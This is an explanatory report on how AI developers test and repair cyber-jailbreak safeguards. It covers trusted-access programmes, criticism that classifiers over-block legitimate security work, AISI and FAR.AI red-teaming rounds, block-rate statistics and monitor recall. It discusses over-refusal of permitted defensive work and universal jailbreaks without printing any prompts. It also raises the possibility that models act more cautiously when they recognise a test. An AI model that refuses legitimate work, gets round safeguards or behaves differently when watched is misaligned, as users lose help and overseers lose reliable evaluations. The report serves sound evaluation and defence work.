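Trusted access lets a developer tighten its public safeguards while still supporting verified security professionals. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber covers work such as confirming reported flaws, analysing malware, building detection systems and checking that software patches work. Individuals can verify their identity, and organisations can apply for whole teams. Individual members must turn on extra account protection to keep access to the models with the strongest security abilities. This condition is sensible because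 a criminal who stole such an account would have much less need of a jailbreak.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels of access in October, so teams can apply for the one that suits their work. All three include Anthropic's most capable models, with classifiers that block less. According to Pogorelec, companies outside the programme can use Mythos 5.2 if they are customers of Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's product for large organisations. They use it through Claude Security, which scans their code for flaws and tracks the repairs. This gives them the stronger model for a particular defensive task without general access to it.

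Access to the stronger model makes a noticeable difference. In an Anthropic test on 1,829 published flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards switched off, rediscovered 81.3%, a difference of about 150 flaws. Either model may have memorized some of the flaws from its training data, so the test doesn't measure the discovery of new flaws very precisely. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model the firm tried had missed one in six of the confirmed flaws Mythos found. Users of Fable 5.2 whose requests are blocked get the older Opus 4.8 rather than Mythos or Opus 5.5.

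A trusted access programme makes a strict patch easier to justify, but only if the developer runs it well. Verification that takes three weeks is no use to a defender who needs help during an attack. The checks must also work for people without a security department, such as volunteers who maintain widely used software.

### Moussouris's criticism, and how the developers answer it

Moussouris wrote about the subject again for Luta Security in July, after Fable 5 came back. She saw Anthropic's admission that false positives had risen as proof of her earlier warning, because routine coding and debugging is "the daily work of defense". She added that most of the organisations in greatest need of help would never qualify for Mythos.

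She repeated that attackers can use open-weight and foreign models, and pointed out that the flaws remain in the software whether or not a model will look for them. She compared the situation to the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption as a munition, so browsers and web services used weak encryption and criminals found data easy to steal. In her view, the pressure now extends beyond Anthropic, because every American developer that wants to avoid being put under export controls too has a reason to make its safeguards oversensitive.

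Moussouris wanted developers to remove only the safeguards most likely to obstruct defenders and raise computing costs. One of her examples was a biology filter that reacted to a question about bee flatulence. That example is weak evidence about security requests, because other classifiers handle them.

Anthropic had given its reasons on June 30, before she wrote. It considered the extra false positives necessary for a wide release and promised to make the classifier more precise. OpenAI defends its GPT-5.6 safeguards similarly, saying that it starts cautiously and adjusts as it learns from real use.

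Anthropic has since reduced the blocking. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that some users of Fable 5.1 could see roughly 60% fewer security interventions per session. According to Pogorelec, early testing of Fable 5.2 in November showed about 60% fewer security blocks than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic described the safeguards as equally robust. A user who saw both reductions in full would have gone from 100 interruptions to 40, and then to 16.

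Anthropic had promised this reduction, but it also supports Moussouris's argument. If Anthropic could remove most of the blocks without weakening the safeguards, most of them had been protecting nobody. Some of the reduction may have come from a rule change, since Anthropic began to allow searches for flaws in source code with Fable 5.1. Some may also have come from research that Anthropic could not have finished by July. In that case, releasing the model in July instead of autumn required the early blocks, and defenders who used it for anything other than security still gained from having it sooner.

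Excessive blocking can also drive customers away. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. A defender who moves to an open-weight model with weak safeguards gets her answers, but the developer's account monitoring no longer covers her work.

Even after these improvements, Anthropic wrote in October that the safeguards on its general models "block most cyber work". Trusted access and Claude Security address much of Moussouris's objection for a bank or a software company with a security team. They do less for the one person who looks after the library's website, who may have no time to apply, no enterprise contract and no past security work to show her purpose.

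## Checking that the fix works

The library can test its PIN check in a few minutes by entering a wrong PIN and then a right one. The program follows the same steps every time, so the result holds for every member. Two tests can't give the same certainty about a safeguard patch, so the developer has to send many requests, both harmful and harmless, and count the results.

A retest has to answer four questions:

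| Question | What to send | What a good result looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Do the safeguards now block the reported bypass? | The exact prompts from the report, many times | Almost no harmful answers |
| Do they block close variants? | New versions that nobody used to build the patch | About the same block rate as for the original |
| Do harmless requests still get through? | The same legitimate requests before and after the patch | Few additional blocks |
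| Does the version tested match the one users get? | The same checks on the public product | The same results as in the test |

A patch can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. A classifier that blocked every request containing code would stop the reported bypass and most variants, but it would also make the model unusable for programming.

### Rerunning the reported bypass

The developer should rerun the reported prompts after the patch and again after every later update, because a change made for another reason can reopen an old gap. Software engineers call this regression testing. OpenAI keeps the jailbreaks from its earlier testing periods and checks that its safeguards still stop them. Outsiders can do the same on a small scale, like the researcher who retried an old jailbreak of Claude in November.

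OpenAI published a before-and-after result for GPT-5.6 Sol. It tested the best universal jailbreak its automated search had found on CyberGym, a set of long tasks based on known flaws in real software. In each task, the model has to study the code and write an input that triggers the flaw. The score is the share of tasks the model solves.

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | CyberGym tasks solved |
|---|---|
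| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, with blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, with safeguards on, before the repair | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, with safeguards on, after the repair | 0% |

Some jailbreaks make a model's work much worse, so the test with blocking switched off is an important control. In that test, this jailbreak lowered Sol's score by only 0.6 percentage points, so the lower scores with blocking on came from the safeguards. At first, the safeguards stopped most of the attacker's work but still let through one task in ten.

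The final 0% is good evidence that OpenAI stopped this attack, but only weak evidence about other attacks, because OpenAI had studied this jailbreak and used it to decide what to strengthen. A different jailbreak might disguise its requests in a way that the new safeguards don't recognise. OpenAI also gave no matching figure for harmless work, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from recognising the attack and how much from blocking more of everything.

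### Testing close variants

An attacker whose jailbreak stops working will probably change the wording first, so the developer needs to test the patch on variants that were not used to build it. Suppose the developer writes 200 variants of a jailbreak, trains a classifier on 150 of them and keeps 50 for testing. If the classifier blocks 99% of the 150 but only 70% of the 50, it has mostly learned the particular wordings in its training data.

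Variations written by one person or one model may be too similar to each other, even if the developer holds some back for testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one way to reduce this problem. OpenAI used automated attackers to write a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, and half of the prompts came from an attacker that had written none of the training data.

OpenAI also reran older cyber jailbreaks against Astra, along with systematic variations of them. It scored them on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to build exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, a program that runs JavaScript. None of the old jailbreaks or their variations produced a successful exploit. But when OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found more jailbreaks that made Astra help develop exploits, and it then added protection against those.

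These results suggest that the repairs cover more than the exact prompts OpenAI had seen, but not every kind of jailbreak. OpenAI reported new jailbreaks for getting "assistance" with exploits, but counted an old one as successful only if it led to a qualifying exploit, so an old jailbreak might still produce some help short of a finished exploit.

### Checking that harmless requests still pass

The harmless test requests should include some that closely resemble the bypass. After Amazon's report, for example, Anthropic needed to know how often Fable 5 still helped programmers repair their own code. A test made up of cooking questions would have shown no change. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its new checks might also interrupt long tasks and work with no obvious connection to security, so developers should test some of those too.

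SecureBio's biology tests show why a developer should publish results for harmful and harmless requests together. The organisation tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on, and OpenAI reports both sets of results:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests that it should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Allowed harmless requests | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra refused many more of the harmful requests, but the share of harmless requests it wrongly refused also rose, from about 1% to 4.7%. The first row alone doesn't show that increase. OpenAI similarly notes that some of the high jailbreak-resistance scores of GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in the GPT-6 family, may reflect a general tendency to refuse, even when the request is legitimate.

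A developer that gives vetted defenders looser limits has to test their access separately. OpenAI measured how often Astra completed security tasks under its standard safeguards and under Daybreak Blue, a tier for approved defenders. Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. For authorised attempts to break into systems, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Approved users could therefore do most of this work despite the stricter public safeguards, although about a quarter of the requests for authorised attacks still failed. These figures don't cover defenders outside the programme, such as a volunteer who maintains a library's website.

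### Testing the version that users get

A retest is useful only if the tested system behaves like the one people use. Safeguards can differ between models in the same family. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the safeguards it had built for GPT-5.6, so a good result for Astra, another model in the family, does not apply to them. Safeguards can also differ between interfaces to the same model. OpenAI monitors Astra for actions its user did not authorise, except when a program uses it through the Chat Completions interface. That monitor looks for misbehaviour by the model rather than jailbreaks, but a jailbreak safeguard could have a similar gap.

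Test results for a model may not hold when it runs under a different setting. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, but it runs with more parallel computing for each answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company generally treated results for GPT-5.5 as valid for Pro, but tested Pro separately where the setting might change the risk or the safeguards needed.

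AISI met this problem when it tested GPT-5.5. Its testers found a universal cyber jailbreak after six hours, but a configuration problem later kept them from verifying OpenAI's final fix. The fix may well have worked, but users of the released version had only OpenAI's assurance that it did.

Testers can catch some configuration errors by first sending a few requests whose results they already know. If the system answers a request that the public version always blocks, the setup is wrong and the remaining results would be misleading. The developer should also repeat a small part of the retest on the public product after release, using an ordinary account.

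These checks matter more when testers use a special version of the system. OpenAI says in an account of its work with CAISI and AISI that it created custom configurations to help AISI test its systems. Such a version can let testers see which safeguard blocked a request, but each difference from the public product could introduce another error.

### AISI's repeated tests of GPT-5.6

AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in several rounds. Between rounds, AISI reported the jailbreaks it had found and OpenAI improved the safeguards, so each later round tested the repaired system. According to OpenAI, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round up to the launch, often within hours.

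OpenAI says that by launch it had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported. It does not report that AISI confirmed those last repairs, and AISI expected further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks. AISI's findings show that skilled testers could keep finding new jailbreaks for the model. This is compatible with the same model's 0% on CyberGym, which OpenAI measured using a jailbreak it had already studied and repaired.

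The rounds were still useful because a developer can add each reported jailbreak to its permanent tests and use it to improve related safeguards. In earlier work with AISI, OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led it to change the product, some to correct how it enforced its rules and some to retrain classifiers. OpenAI also tested its monitoring system against a set of AISI's universal jailbreaks, so the repairs had to work on more than one attack.

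The six hours for GPT-5.5 and the "hours" for GPT-5.6 don't show that the safeguards failed to improve. AISI's testers may have become faster with practice and may have had better access in later rounds. To measure progress, a developer would need to record the testers' time, experience and access in each round and keep them as similar as possible.

### Why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in the same model

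FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Sol in its July comparison, although AISI had found one in every round. FAR.AI had the same access to Sol as a customer, while AISI could also see the classifiers' verdicts as they appeared, the reasoning of the monitor that makes the final blocking decision, and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, which allows a tester to look for cases the policy describes badly.

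FAR.AI spread its work over several models and five subjects, using jailbreaks chosen in advance, while AISI's testers worked on one model through repeated rounds and could adapt their approach as they went. FAR.AI also tested Sol after OpenAI had worked on fixing the jailbreaks AISI reported.

The published results don't show how much each difference mattered. A developer could find out by giving an automated search like FAR.AI's the same feedback that AISI had, or by giving AISI's experts only ordinary access for the same number of hours. However, an attacker can use a jailbreak without the extra access needed to find it. If someone leaked one of AISI's prompts before OpenAI fixed the problem, it could work for people who had never seen the monitor's reasoning.

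### Calculation 1: no successes in 300 attempts

Suppose a developer sends 300 jailbroken requests to a repaired system and gets no harmful answers. If the true success rate were 1%, each attempt would fail 99% of the time, and the chance that all 300 failed would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%

If 300 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At a true rate of 0.5%, 300 failures in a row would happen about 22% of the time. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three estimates the upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of attempts, which here gives 3/300, or 1%. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

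The calculation assumes that:

- every attempt has the same chance of success
- the result of one attempt does not affect or predict another
- the test requests resemble what attackers will send
- the grader recognises every harmful answer

The second assumption often fails. If the 300 attempts consist of ten prompts sent 30 times each, and each prompt either always works or never does, the developer has made only ten independent attempts. The true success rate could then be as high as 26%. Grader errors matter less here. If the grader missed 11.4% of successes, as FAR.AI's did in its cyber sample, the limit would rise from about 1% to about 1.1%.

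The third assumption matters most for a safeguard patch. If an attacker invents a different technique, his requests are no longer the kind the developer tested, so the 1% limit does not apply to them.

### Calculation 2: a 99% block rate and a persistent attacker

Now suppose the safeguards block 99% of attempts. If an attacker tries *n* times, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is:

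1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Attempts by one attacker | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

If a classifier blocked 99% of attempts and 1,000 people each tried ten times, about 96 of them would get at least one harmful answer. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for Amazon's technique is also a rate for individual cases, so it does not mean that the classifier would stop over 99% of the people who try it. The exact rate makes a large difference. An attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of success at a block rate of 99%, but a 9.5% chance at 99.9%.

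This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, each has the same 1% chance of working, the attacker can keep trying indefinitely, and one success is enough. A ban after 20 blocked attempts would limit his chance of success to about 18%, if he could not open another account. His chance would rise if he learned from each failure, but repeating a prompt that never works would not help him.

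Real attempts can depart far from these assumptions, as they did in Gray Swan's November contest. If every attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, anyone who made 100 attempts would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Participants made more than 1,200 attempts each on average, but only about a quarter of them ever succeeded. Some may have made very few attempts, but the successes were probably also concentrated among people who found a working technique and reused it.

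An attacker who needed 20 restricted answers, with an independent 1% chance of getting one on each attempt, would need about 2,000 attempts on average unless he had a universal jailbreak. The CyberGym test measures the danger of a universal jailbreak better than the block rate for single messages does.

OpenAI now reports the results of one of its jailbreak tests in a way that accounts for persistent attackers. Automated attackers get multiple attempts and can adjust their approach after each reply. The model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt. This test covers the model without its outer safeguards, but developers could report results for the complete system in the same way.

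### What the monitor's 80.6% does and does not measure

Developers also retest the systems that watch conversations. The 80.6% for Sol's monitoring system is its recall on cybersecurity, meaning the share it flagged of the cases it should have caught. OpenAI built the test set to be difficult, using three kinds of material:

- borderline or plausibly high-risk conversations from real use
- conversations that its investigators wanted the system to catch
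- artificial examples of behaviour that OpenAI had not yet seen from users

Subject experts and OpenAI employees checked the examples. OpenAI chose hard cases, and openly malicious requests are probably easier to recognise, so the result does not mean that one in five harmful requests in ordinary traffic gets past the monitor.

However, a new jailbreak could be harder to catch than the hard cases, because OpenAI could include only behaviour that it had seen or imagined, and an attacker may try something else. Recall also doesn't measure false positives.

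In a retest, the change in recall on the same cases is more informative than the recall itself. The developer should state how many cases it used, because an increase from 80% to 83% could be due to chance in a small test. A recall of 80.6% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way with 100 randomly chosen cases, and about 2.5 points with 1,000.

### Whether newer models have changed the pattern

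In September, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, without the outer safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of them and Sol refused 59.0%. The comparison probably exaggerates the improvement, because automated attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. Astra also did better than Sol against attackers that could adapt. These attackers were quite different from those OpenAI had used in training, so Astra had learned more than how to recognise old prompts.

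Four private organisations also tested Astra, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. This is encouraging, since private testers did find problems in GPT-5.6, but OpenAI had changed the test. It now checked how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak unlocked and then whether the model could still do the work, whereas the earlier test started by looking for forbidden output on several examples. The testers may also have had less access. OpenAI mentions giving them feedback on which safeguards blocked a request, but doesn't mention showing them the monitor's reasoning, which the GPT-5.6 testers could read.

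OpenAI's account of Astra's jailbreak testing includes no round by AISI, which had broken GPT-5.6's safeguards every time, so it is unclear whether AISI would have broken Astra's too. OpenAI's own searches still found new jailbreaks, so the safest conclusion is that known attacks had become much less useful and new ones harder to find.

Some of that progress was lost in November, when GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol proved less resistant to jailbreaks. In his review of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI partly solved the problem by changing how the models refuse requests. Because a new model may be less resistant than the old one, a developer has to rerun its tests on both harmful and harmless requests before each release.

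GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as this ability grows. If a model were more cautious during a test than in ordinary use, a retest would make its safeguards look stronger than they were. Developers can reduce this risk by using realistic requests and comparing the results with what happens after release.

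AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 1, 2026) measures ability rather than safeguards. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards and tested the models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke in. The result does not show whether a jailbreak would work on the public versions, but it does show the level of ability that their safeguards must now restrict.

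OpenAI's results should not be applied to other companies' newest models. Neither Anthropic's general statement about the robustness of Claude Fable 5.2 nor Gray Swan's figures for Google's Gemini 4 Neon show how often a repaired security jailbreak still works.
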